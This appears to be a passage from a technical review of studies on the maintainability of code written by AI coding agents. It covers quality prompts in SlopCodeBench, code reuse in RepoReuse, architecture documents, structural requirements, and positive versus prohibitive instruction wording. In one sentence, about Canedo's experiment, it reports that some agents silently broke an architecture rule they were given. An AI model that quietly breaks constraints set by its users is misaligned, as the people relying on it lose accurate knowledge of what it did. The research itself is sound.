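Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity for all three models, and anti-slop always lowered them more. It reduced erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%. With anti-slop, GPT 5.5's code was less eroded than the average human repository and almost as concise. The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, also shows the effect in MiniMax M2.7, a much weaker model. Its erosion was 0.73 with the bare prompt and 0.51 with anti-slop, and its verbosity fell from 0.47 to 0.38.

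Some of this improvement comes from an overlap between the prompt and the scores. The prompt lists single-use variables, which count towards verbosity, as well as god functions and if/else ladders, which erosion measures. An agent that follows the list will therefore score better even if its code is no easier to change in other respects. The result does show that agents follow such a list when they write whole programs, which the tests of adherence in small tasks couldn't establish.

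The effect on correctness is less certain. Under the strict rule, GPT 5.5 passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the bare prompt and 18 with anti-slop. This gap is weak evidence of a serious loss, because a few early mistakes can make many checkpoints fail under that rule, and the total costs suggest that Orlanski and colleagues ran each combination only once. Counting only the current checkpoint's tests, GPT 5.5 passed 55 checkpoints with the bare prompt and 47 with anti-slop, while GPT 5.4 passed 46 with the bare prompt and 50 with anti-slop. On average, the strict rate fell by 2.4 percentage points with anti-slop and 3.6 with plan-first. A small loss of correctness seems likely, but the experiment is too small to show how large it is.

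### A better start and the same rate of decay

The averages in the table don't show whether the prompts slowed the decay. If verbosity grows by about the same amount *g* at each checkpoint, its value at checkpoint *k* is roughly

$$v_k = v_1 + g\,(k-1)$$

An instruction can lower the starting value $v_1$, the growth *g*, or both. Orlanski and colleagues found that code written with their prompts started cleaner but then got worse at about the same rate as code written without them. GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the exception, and its code was better at the end of the problems than at the beginning.

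A lower start still delays the decay. For GPT 5.5, the anti-slop prompt reduced verbosity by 0.11. At the average growth of 0.0144 per checkpoint, the agent with the prompt would need about eight more checkpoints (0.11 / 0.0144) to reach the verbosity that the agent without it already has. The same calculation for erosion gives about eleven checkpoints (0.28 / 0.0264). These figures are only illustrations, because the growth rates are averages over all the agents and GPT 5.5 may differ. No problem in the benchmark has more than eight checkpoints, so the benefit would last to the end of even the longest one. In a project that goes through hundreds of changes, a delay of eight or eleven checkpoints matters far less unless someone cleans up the code in the meantime.

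The wording of the prompts may partly explain why they didn't slow the growth. From the second checkpoint on, anti-slop included the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes", which discourages the agent from reworking existing code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the code also decayed under plan-first, which had no such line and ended with a refactoring step. Neither prompt mentioned duplication, which drove the rise in verbosity. Both also included instructions to avoid large numbers of helper methods, although moving shared logic into a helper is the usual way to remove a copy. A prompt to look for existing code and merge copies might slow the growth more, but Orlanski and colleagues didn't test one.

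A much longer experiment suggests that quality prompts may rearrange complexity more than they reduce it. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 carry out 60 successive change requests on one part of a web application, each in a new session. One version of the application used Spring, a common Java framework, and the agent added each new business rule to an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, where each rule became a separate function. For each version, ten runs used only the change requests, and ten added a plain-language paragraph asking for well-structured code.

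| Average over the last 12 requests | Spring, bare request | Spring, quality paragraph | OfficeFloor, bare request | OfficeFloor, quality paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 652 | 694 | 656 | 681 |
| Total cognitive complexity | 323 | 293 | 319 | 289 |

The paragraph slightly raised total cyclomatic complexity and lowered cognitive complexity, which penalises nesting, by about 9%. An agent that splits long methods into shorter, flatter ones would produce this pattern, because every function adds at least 1 to the cyclomatic total, even if it has no branches. Sagenschneider also tested other outside controls, such as a quality check that could trigger a refactoring. Across all of them, total complexity stayed fairly steady, while its distribution over files and classes shifted considerably in the Spring version and hardly at all in the OfficeFloor version. Sagenschneider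 is affiliated with OfficeFloor and so has an interest in how the frameworks compare, but the totals stayed steady in both. Since erosion measures how complexity is distributed, some of the improvement in SlopCodeBench may also come from spreading the same logic over more functions.

### Newer models and repeated reminders

Models from the second half of 2026 write less wasteful code without improving structure nearly as much. These are some of the results on Snorkel AI's leaderboard in November:

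| Model and reasoning effort | Strict rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 | $0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

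GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the average for human repositories, but every model in the table has an erosion well above the human average of 0.34. The leaderboard doesn't name the prompt for each run. If the new models had the bare prompt, as in the benchmark's main evaluation, then the older GPT 5.5 wrote less eroded code than any of them when given anti-slop, a short list of instructions. Anti-slop more than halved the erosion of GPT 5.5's code and added 11% to the cost. By comparison, raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5.5 from medium to extra high lowered erosion from 0.70 to 0.50 and quadrupled the cost.

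A different kind of written instruction also works on recent models. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, published in November 2026, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri ran 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems twice for each of four models. In some runs, after every turn in which the agent changed code, the harness added a fixed reminder to the context to reread each changed function, simplify nested logic, move separate responsibilities into clearly named helpers, merge repeated branches and make sure the tests covered the function. The reminder also warned against meaningless wrappers and refactoring that got in the way of finishing the task.

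| Model | Final erosion with the reminder | Change in erosion from no reminder | Change in share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.383 | −4.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.202 | −0.8 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.180 | −1.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.133 | −1.4 points |

The reminder clearly reduced erosion for every model, but by very different amounts. It almost eliminated erosion in Haiku's code, while Luna's stayed about as eroded as the average agent program in the original study. None of the changes in correctness was statistically significant, but all four estimates are negative. The combined estimate is −1.4 points (95% interval −3.3 to +0.5), so this experiment doesn't rule out a small loss.

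The timing may help, because McMillan found that adherence falls as a session goes on, and a message after each change keeps the rule close to the code it applies to. But Chapados and colleagues didn't test the same text as an ordinary instruction at the start of the session, so the wording may matter as much as the repetition. The comparison also uses the final code, so the drop could come from a cleaner start, slower decay or both. When the message also listed every changed function that exceeded a complexity limit, erosion fell almost to zero in all four models.

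The reminder did much less outside SlopCodeBench. In Commit0, a benchmark where agents rebuild Python libraries from their specifications, it lowered erosion for Haiku and Luna by 0.078 and 0.036 and had no detectable effect for the other two models. In SWE-EVO, where agents update an existing project to its next release, it had no significant effect on any single model. Older code makes up most of a SWE-EVO project, so even a clear improvement in the new code could barely change the total. Still, the result suggests that adding such an instruction to a mature project is unlikely to improve its overall structure soon.

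### Whether decay harms later work

A lower erosion score is only useful if eroded code causes trouble later. In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between erosion and whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.018, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship). Erosion was weakly correlated with higher cost at the next checkpoint (0.167), but the number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for passing and 0.502 for cost. Larger programs may belong to harder problems, so these correlations can't show what causes the failures or higher costs.

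Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this question in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* using CodeThread, a method that turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. They took a real project just before a developer resolved an issue, deleted the bodies of certain functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version if it passed the existing tests and didn't already resolve the issue. The same agent then tried to resolve the issue twice, once in the original human code and once in its own version. The two versions behaved the same on the existing tests.

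The experiment tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent resolved fewer issues when it built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger tasks from professional codebases. One combination showed no difference, and in three the agent did better on agent code, including a gain of 6.2 points for Claude based on only 16 tasks. The average drop across models was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. Each attempt ran only once, so the individual figures are noisy, but the direction is fairly consistent.

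To find the cause, Patel and colleagues looked at 405 cases in which the agent succeeded when starting from one version of the code and failed when starting from the other. Changes in how the code checked its input or handled errors predicted which version would lead to success, while differences in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and size did not. If the agent's version differed from the human one in its input checks or error handling, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the human code would have raised an error. The existing tests passed either way, but the next change could depend on that behavior.

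Another possible explanation for this result is that the agent's code behaves differently from the human code, even though it may be no harder to change. Developers wrote the tests for the later issue with the human code in front of them, so the tests may check for a particular error that the agent's version never raises. This explanation is incomplete, since a language model that reviewed the failures on agent code traced only about a fifth of them to such a difference. If it is right, though, the most useful line in the anti-slop prompt may be the one about unusual defensive checks and error handlers, and neither erosion nor verbosity would fully measure its benefit.

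Errors that an agent leaves behind appear to do far more damage than untidy structure. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-STEP, a test with 168 tasks in which agents work through 963 consecutive pull requests in six Python repositories. Tests that treat each request separately overestimated success by up to 20 percentage points. Shastry and colleagues attribute this gap to the "spillover" of earlier code that was inefficient or contained bugs, but the overall gap doesn't show how much of the harm came from structure and how much from bugs. The agents also added more cognitive complexity and technical debt than human developers, even when their code passed the tests.

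Two experiments with newer models suggest that bugs and missing features in earlier work make later work more likely to fail. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, start from work that another agent had submitted as complete although it still failed some tests. On one set of programming tasks, the models' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from the original code. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) had nine models extend their own code through 5 to 15 large steps. The models passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Some of that gap must arise because hard tasks produce several failures in a row. Neither experiment measured code quality.

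Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, came closest to isolating the effect of code structure. They built six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same but differed in how many warnings a static-analysis tool raised. For three pairs, agents made a clean codebase messier by merging functions, copying logic and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy codebase. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, or 660 attempts in total.

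The pass rate was 91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no real difference to success. But on cleaner code the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. These differences varied greatly by task. In one project, cleaning had replaced two switch statements of several hundred lines with named helpers, and the agent needed 35% fewer input tokens because it could search for the right helper by name. In another, cleaning had added helpers around the central function but left the function itself unchanged, and the agent needed 8% more input tokens. Of the 27 tasks designed to involve the affected code, 16 took fewer input tokens on the cleaner code and 11 took more. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analysis tool, so finding no effect on the pass rate went against their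 employer's interest.

Chapados and colleagues suspect that simpler code will lead to fewer errors only in much larger codebases and over longer series of changes. The repositories in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment had between 26,000 and 137,000 lines, far more than a SlopCodeBench program, and the pass rate still didn't differ. However, each task there was a single change, so small difficulties could not build up. The token savings are also modest compared with the cost of the instructions. In SlopCodeBench, the quality prompts raised the average cost per checkpoint by about 12%, even after counting whatever the agents saved at later checkpoints by working on cleaner code.

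## Whether telling agents to reuse code and respect an architecture works

Neither of the quality prompts in SlopCodeBench told agents to look for existing code before writing more. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar request by giving agents a list of the functions they had written earlier and encouraging their reuse. The list more than doubled reuse in the one model tested both with and without it, but agents still rewrote many of the listed functions, and did so more often as the work went on. Experiments on architecture suggest that agents largely build the design a document describes, although the resulting program may work less well.

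### How RepoReuse measures reuse

The benchmark, RepoReuse, came out in September 2026. It has 75 chains of tasks, each with about five turns. The tasks are set in five established Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. At each turn, the agent starts a new session, gets a new requirement and writes a module with three functions. Its modules from earlier turns stay in the repository.

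To know what an agent could have reused, Ma and colleagues built each task around functions that already existed. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the calls from one function to the next through the library and picked a group that belonged together. It then wrote a requirement, which never names the library functions, and a reference solution that calls them. The functions that the reference solution calls are the turn's targets. From the second turn on, a turn has on average 1.9 targets from the original library and 2.4 that the agent wrote itself. For each kind,

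$$\text{reuse rate} = \frac{\text{targets that the new code calls}}{\text{all targets}}$$

In an example from the paper, a turn has two reuse targets from the library and two from the agent's earlier work. The agent calls one from each group and writes its own versions of the others. All the tests pass, but both reuse rates are 1/2.

An agent can fail to reuse a target function because it never found it, or because it found it and wrote a new one anyway. To tell these apart, Ma and colleagues recorded whether the agent had opened at least one line of the target during that turn.

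They also counted a target as rewritten if the new code didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions the target relies on, excluding Python's built-ins. This rule covers only targets that rely on at least three functions. The count is rough because it misses copies that do the same job by other means and may include code that calls many of the same functions for a different purpose.

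### Agents read their own functions and still rewrite them

Ma and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.3, each in two harnesses, for 3,000 turns in total. These are the averages over the eight combinations:

| | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets that the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets that the agent reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
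| Own earlier functions that the agent reused | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Chains with at least one rewritten target so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

By the fifth turn, agents opened far less of the relevant library code but called almost as much of it. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents picked up the calls from their own earlier modules, where they could see how to use a library function without opening it. Reading less of the library is therefore not always a failure.

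The decline in agents' reuse of their own functions is harder to explain. In every combination of model and harness, agents opened at least 98.9% of these functions. The requirement also gave each earlier function's location, arguments, return value and behaviour, under the sentence "You are encouraged to reuse their public interfaces". Even so, the agents often wrote the logic again.

In one seaborn chain, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a function at the fourth turn that centres a column of numbers within groups by subtracting each group's mean. The fifth requirement was for summaries of centred values, and it listed that function. The agent read the function's source in full, then wrote the grouping and centring again in a module of 262 lines. The reference solution calls the earlier function and is 68 lines long. Both pass all ten tests.

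The earlier function may have been awkward to reuse because it returned plain tuples, which the agent would have had to unpack before calculating anything further. A developer might have moved the shared calculation into a helper that both modules could call, but the benchmark's instructions forbade changes to existing files. Agents may therefore duplicate somewhat less code in ordinary work, where they can edit existing files.

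The rise from 13.8% to 50.8% looks like an acceleration, but the measure is cumulative, so a chain with one rewritten target stays in the count for good. If each turn had the same independent 13.8% chance of producing a rewritten target, the share after five turns would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.138)^5 = 0.52$$

Ma and colleagues observed almost exactly this. Duplicates accumulate because nobody removes them, and the figures don't show that agents create them faster in later turns.

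DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reused about 85% of its own functions, compared with about 68% for Qwen3.7-Plus. By the last turn, DeepSeek had left duplicates in 25% to 33% of chains, depending on the harness, and Qwen in 57% to 69%. Reuse below 100% isn't necessarily a failure, because the reference solution is only one good way to write the module.

### What listing the functions changed

To find out how much the list helped, Ma and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-Plus through all 75 chains with three versions of the requirement. The first left out all information about earlier turns. The second was the usual version, which listed the functions and encouraged the agent to reuse them. The third replaced the list with the complete source code of the earlier modules. The repository contained the modules in all three cases.

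| Information about earlier turns | Own functions reused | Library targets read | Tests passed | Chains with a rewritten target by turn five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 72.4% | 89.3% |
| List and encouragement | 67.8% | 35.1% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 70.2% | 94.7% |

The list more than doubled reuse, while the full source code did not help. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents need a compact overview of the existing code, and that when given the source they tend to rewrite its logic instead of importing it. The comparison can't fully support this conclusion because the list came with encouragement and the source code did not, so the gain may come from the list, the encouragement or both.

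The encouragement probably wasn't enough by itself. In all three versions, the instructions also said the requirement might mention existing modules and told the agent to "find and reuse them where it makes sense". With only this general request, the agent reused 30% of its own functions.

Listing functions also led the agent to open about half as many files, and its reuse of library functions, which weren't on the list, fell from 58.9% to 50.5%. Total reuse still rose. With 1.9 library targets and 2.4 of its own per turn, the agent at these rates called roughly 1.8 of 4.3 targets without the list and 2.6 with it. But listing only some shared helpers in an instruction file may make the agent less likely to find the others.

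Even with the list, Qwen3.7-Plus's reuse of its own targets fell from 82.9% at the second turn to 58.9% at the fifth. By then the list had grown from three functions to twelve, which may have made each one easier to overlook. A complete list might work even less well in a project with hundreds of helpers.

Giving an agent a list of functions and encouraging it to reuse them is a mild instruction, since the agent still decides whether to do so. A stricter rule might require the agent to search for an existing function before writing a new one, or to explain why it didn't use a listed function. Ma and colleagues tested nothing stronger than encouragement, so RepoReuse doesn't show how much duplication a strict rule would prevent.

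### What an architecture document changes

An agent has to do more to follow architecture rules than to reuse code, because the rules govern how the parts of a program fit together. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites three experiments whose results seem to conflict. An architecture document brought code closer to the intended design, structural requirements made programs fail more tests, and detailed prompts did not keep capable models from writing bloated code.

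The favourable result comes from *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026). Cervantes and colleagues had a language model read the requirements and an architecture document, draw up an implementation plan and then write the code under human oversight. They ran three experiments in a case study built around a ReAct-style agent, which alternates between reasoning and actions. The architecture document substantially improved conformance to the design. Adding an explicit plan further improved modularity and the correctness of the main use case.

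Canedo (2026) quantified the same kind of effect in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*. The task was to build a project and task management system that responded to 25 routes (web addresses). The architecture had five services, for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications. Each service kept its own data and could not call another directly. Instead, it announced events through a shared component, the event bus, and other services reacted to them.

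Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the system three times from the functional requirements alone and three times with a prose description of the architecture. The same model then scored the results from 1 to 10:

| | Requirements only | With the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
| Compliance with its rules | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Completeness | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| Code quality | 7.33 | 9.00 |

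Without the description, the agent wrote a simpler program with no event bus, in which every request handler used one shared data store. With the description, it built most of the intended structure and used about as many tokens.

The scores for adherence and compliance exaggerate the benefit, because they compare the code with a particular design and an agent that had never seen the design could hardly score well. The gain in code quality is more informative, but it is based on a model's ratings of only six programs. When GPT-5 rescored 30 programs from Canedo's wider experiment, its overall scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original model's. An automatic check of the components, imports and routes also found little difference: compliance was 96.8% without the description and 100% with it. That check can't be very sensitive, since programs that had no event bus got almost full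 marks.

In the wider experiment, Canedo gave six models the same architecture in five formats, for 90 runs. The formats ranged from ordinary prose and diagrams to TypeScript interfaces, which define in code the functions that each service must offer. The format made no real difference for Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores were between 8.33 and 8.50, but it mattered more for weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the import rules ten times over three runs with prose, but never with interfaces and explicit rules about which files could import which. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented a third of the routes with prose and all of them with interfaces. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, got its lowest overall score with interfaces. Stronger models have appeared since, so teams that use them can probably describe an architecture in plain prose.

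### Structural requirements and failing programs

Canedo checked whether the program had a handler for each route, but not whether the handler gave the right answer. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested the programs' behaviour in *Constraint Decay*. They asked agents to build the same web backend (the part of a web application that stores data and answers requests) in 80 versions across eight frameworks. Every version had to offer the same functions and was run against the same tests, but the task prescribed more of the internal structure for some versions than for others.

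At the lowest level, L0, the task named only the web framework, and the agent could choose everything else. At the highest, L3, it also required three things:

- clean architecture, a design that separates the program into layers
- a particular database, PostgreSQL or SQLite
- an object-relational mapper, a library that presents database records as objects in the program

The main score was the average share of individual test checks that a program passed. Dente and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, in two harnesses, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenHands. For two of the models, the scores over all 80 versions were:

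| Model and harness | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |

Among the eight combinations of model and harness that passed more than half the checks at L0, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from L0 to L3 (Ghimire and Damian report 27). Few programs were fully correct at L3. MiniMax M2.5 in OpenHands did best at that level, passing 78.6% of the checks, but only 8.3% of its programs passed them all.

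The agents mostly obeyed the structural requirements. Dente and colleagues gave a program zero if it broke any of them, but the average loss would still have been 28 points without this penalty. When they examined 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, they attributed only 1% to a broken requirement. In about 71%, the program started and had the right routes but behaved incorrectly, often because a database query returned the wrong records.

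Most of the loss came from the database. By comparing versions of the task that differed in a single requirement, Dente and colleagues estimated the cost of each:

| Requirement | Change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 points |
| SQLite | −14.3 points |
| Clean architecture | −9.1 points |
| SQLAlchemy (object-relational mapper) | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize (object-relational mapper) | −0.6 points |

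The 9.1-point loss for clean architecture is a better estimate of the effect of an architecture rule than the loss for a database, because a database is an extra component that the agent has to configure and query correctly. That is still a substantial loss for a requirement that adds nothing a user could see, although newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

Prescribing a structure may also affect agents' success differently in an existing project, where the agent can copy the structure around it. Dente and colleagues removed features from finished versions of the same application, which already had layers, PostgreSQL and an object-relational mapper, and asked agents to write them again. GPT-5.2 completed 50% of these tasks in one harness and 55% in the other, and GPT-5 mini completed 15% and 48%. The tasks were hard for the agents, but there was no version without the prescribed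 structure for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the structure.

### General requests for modular code

*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) makes the least encouraging claim about prompts. It reports that more capable models write more bloated and tightly coupled code, and that detailed prompting doesn't prevent it. Code is tightly coupled if a change in one part forces changes in others. The paper's experiments only weakly support the claim about prompting.

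In one experiment, five models solved 90 programming-contest problems, first with a one-line prompt and then with a longer one. A static-analysis tool checked the code for signs of poor design, called code smells, such as functions that exceed a recommended length. Qwen3-Coder 480B wrote 11 overlong functions with the short prompt and 13 with the longer one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5 and 8. Llama 3.3 wrote none with either prompt, and a sample of human solutions to the same problems contained one.

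These counts are small, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the longer prompt set no explicit limit on function length, such as 20 lines. It mainly specified the format of the answer. It also required the core logic to be in a single method called `solution`, which could have made that method longer. Long functions also don't always mean worse work. The larger models often wrote them while trying to handle difficult cases, whereas the smaller ones tended to submit short programs that could not solve the problem.

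For larger programs, Zhu and colleagues used MetaGPT, a framework in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer, with Qwen3-Coder 480B as the only model. They asked for five applications, including a Pac-Man game and an online bookshop, each in four versions with progressively more features. In preliminary trials, agents often put everything into one script or one enormous class, so every prompt asked for object-oriented code and separate modules.

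The agents divided the code into files in a way that made little sense. Related behaviour was scattered over several files, and a few "manager" classes contained most of the logic. Zhu and colleagues call this a "modular mirage". The number of architectural smells was strongly correlated with the number of lines of code (0.94), which is partly to be expected, since a larger program has more places for a smell to occur.

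The finding that detailed prompts don't help comes from comparing the four versions of each application, which had similar numbers of smells. But the later prompts described more features, such as coins that a player can collect and spend, and gave no further guidance on the design. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can satisfy a request to "modularize" a project without producing a good design, but not what a more precise request would achieve.

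### Why the results differ

Canedo's agents received a design that already named the services, assigned the data and specified which parts could communicate. Zhu and colleagues asked for modules and left those decisions to the agents. RepoReuse shows a similar difference for duplication. A general request to reuse code where it made sense had much less effect than a list that named the functions. In both cases, the more specific instructions leave the agent less to judge, but they save limited work because a developer has to make those judgements first and keep the instructions up to date.

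The experiments also measured different outcomes, so better conformance to the prescribed structure in one is compatible with fewer passing tests in another. Most of the failed programs that Dente and colleagues examined followed the structure but gave wrong answers.

In Canedo's experiment, a sound rule made one feature harder to get right. When someone comments on a task, the system has to notify the person responsible for the task. The comment service doesn't have that person's name, and the architecture forbids it to query the task service. In the best solutions, the router, which receives all web requests, looked up the person and passed the name along with the comment. Other agents used more awkward workarounds or silently broke the rule. A program with a single shared data store would not have had this problem.

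Cervantes and colleagues found that an explicit plan may recover some of the lost correctness. SlopCodeBench's plan-first prompt did not produce this gain, but under that prompt the agent had to plan without a design to work from.

A design is also easier to follow in a new project than in an old one. Canedo's agents had no existing code that could contradict the document, and each built the system only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the structure would survive later changes. Voria and colleagues examined real commits, where existing code and the demands of the task could conflict with the rules, and found that agents followed architecture rules less than half the time.

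## Positive instructions compared with prohibitions

Developers can word most rules about code quality as positive instructions or as prohibitions. For example, "Reuse the functions in src/shared/" and "do not duplicate code" have much the same aim. Prohibitions come naturally to developers who add a rule after an agent has made a mistake, but *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide to its models, advises, "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". Based on more than 5,000 runs of Claude Code, *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends rules about what the agent must not do.

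Neither side compared two wordings of the same rule about code quality. They also measured different things, so their results conflict less than their advice does.

### What the makers of the models advise

Anthropic's advice appears in a passage about formatting answers. In its example, the user replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing prose paragraphs. Positive wording is easy here because the alternative to a bulleted list is simple to name.

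Anthropic uses prohibitions freely elsewhere in the same guide. One example improves the rule "NEVER use ellipses" by keeping the prohibition and adding a reason, that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The guide also warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to over-engineer, and its sample prompt against this consists mostly of prohibitions. It tells the model not to add features or refactor beyond the request, create helpers for one-time operations, or design for hypothetical future requirements. SlopCodeBench's anti-slop prompt took a similar approach.

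OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has no general rule about positive or negative wording. Its sample coding instructions begin with a positive one about duplication: "Reuse existing logic in the user's repo when you can." They then list what to reuse, including classes, methods and APIs. Other instructions tell the model to avoid unnecessary abstraction and not to use dense one-line expressions as a substitute for simplicity. OpenAI offers these as starting points and gives no test results for them.

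According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company also replaced prohibitions in Claude Code's system prompt with a positive instruction. The old prompt included instructions to write no comments by default and never to write multi-line comment blocks. These bans were wrong for some requests, since a user might want more comments and very complex code might need them. The new instruction is to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

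The same revision removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on Anthropic's coding evaluations. This result doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because Anthropic also deleted examples and repeated instructions and moved some material into files that the agent loads only when it needs them. Shortening a prompt may help by itself. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report from OpenAI that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents.

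In that interview, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the team now uses fewer "do not do this" instructions because Claude reacts very strongly to them, which causes confusion when a user later asks for something they forbid. Shihipar's colleague Cat Wu gave the example of an old prompt that told Claude always to verify changes to a user interface, which made no sense when a user only wanted a quick correction to a line of text. That instruction was worded positively, and it failed because it allowed no exceptions.

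Wu also told Willison that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. The team's evaluations mainly measure whether Claude makes the right decisions, fixes the bug and passes the tests, so they might miss a change in wording that made code harder to maintain.

### Why a prohibition might fail

A prohibition identifies an unwanted pattern but not its replacement. An agent that obeys the rule "do not put database queries in the request handlers" still has to decide where the queries go, and it may choose another bad place. The rule could also make the agent more likely to put queries in the handlers, because a language model's output depends on all the text in its context, including the phrase "database queries in the request handlers". This effect is called priming. The instruction "Put every database query in src/storage/" avoids both problems.

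Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested priming in a much simpler setting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had to complete 2,500 prompts with exactly one English word. Each prompt had an obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first measured *P*, the probability that the model would give this answer when nothing forbade it. The model then answered each prompt 16 times with an added instruction not to use that word, for a total of 40,000 answers. The probability that an answer broke the ban roughly followed a logistic function of *P*:

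$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76P)}}$$

| *P* | Violations according to the formula | Violations that Rana measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% for *P* below 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 21% for *P* from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1 | 45% | 44% for *P* of 0.8 or more |

The model broke the ban more often when the forbidden word was the one it would normally have chosen. But the ban still had a large effect when *P* was 0.8 or more, where the model gave the word 44% of the time, compared with at least 80% without the ban. The formula describes averages, and results for individual prompts varied widely.

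Priming accounted for a minority of the failures. For this analysis, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's single most likely answer contained the forbidden word. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes. In 40% of the failures, the ban had lowered the probability noticeably but not enough, and in the other 33% it had made little difference. The model's attention to the forbidden word exceeded its attention to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison with successes, so claims that rely on that version may exaggerate the role of priming.

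Rana expects a rule that avoids naming the word would prevent some of the priming failures, but would not help where the model's habit outweighs the ban. The experiment didn't test alternative wordings.

Forbidding a word in a small model is very different from forbidding a design habit in a coding agent. Qwen had to answer in one word, while an agent can reread and change its code. Many of Rana's bans also left no good answer, since the capital of France has no other one-word name, whereas a rule about code usually leaves an acceptable alternative. Priming may also work differently for design habits, because the phrase "do not duplicate code" doesn't contain the code that the agent might copy.

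Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, tested rules about code, such as which libraries a program may use. One language model wrote a design, another wrote the program and another reviewed it. Each of the 12 tasks had six rules, two of which went against what a model would normally do. Scripts checked the code from 247 complete runs. The models followed those two rules 90.5% of the time and the other four 99.8% of the time, a gap of 9.3 percentage points. That is somewhat larger than the gaps Huang and colleagues found in a similar comparison.

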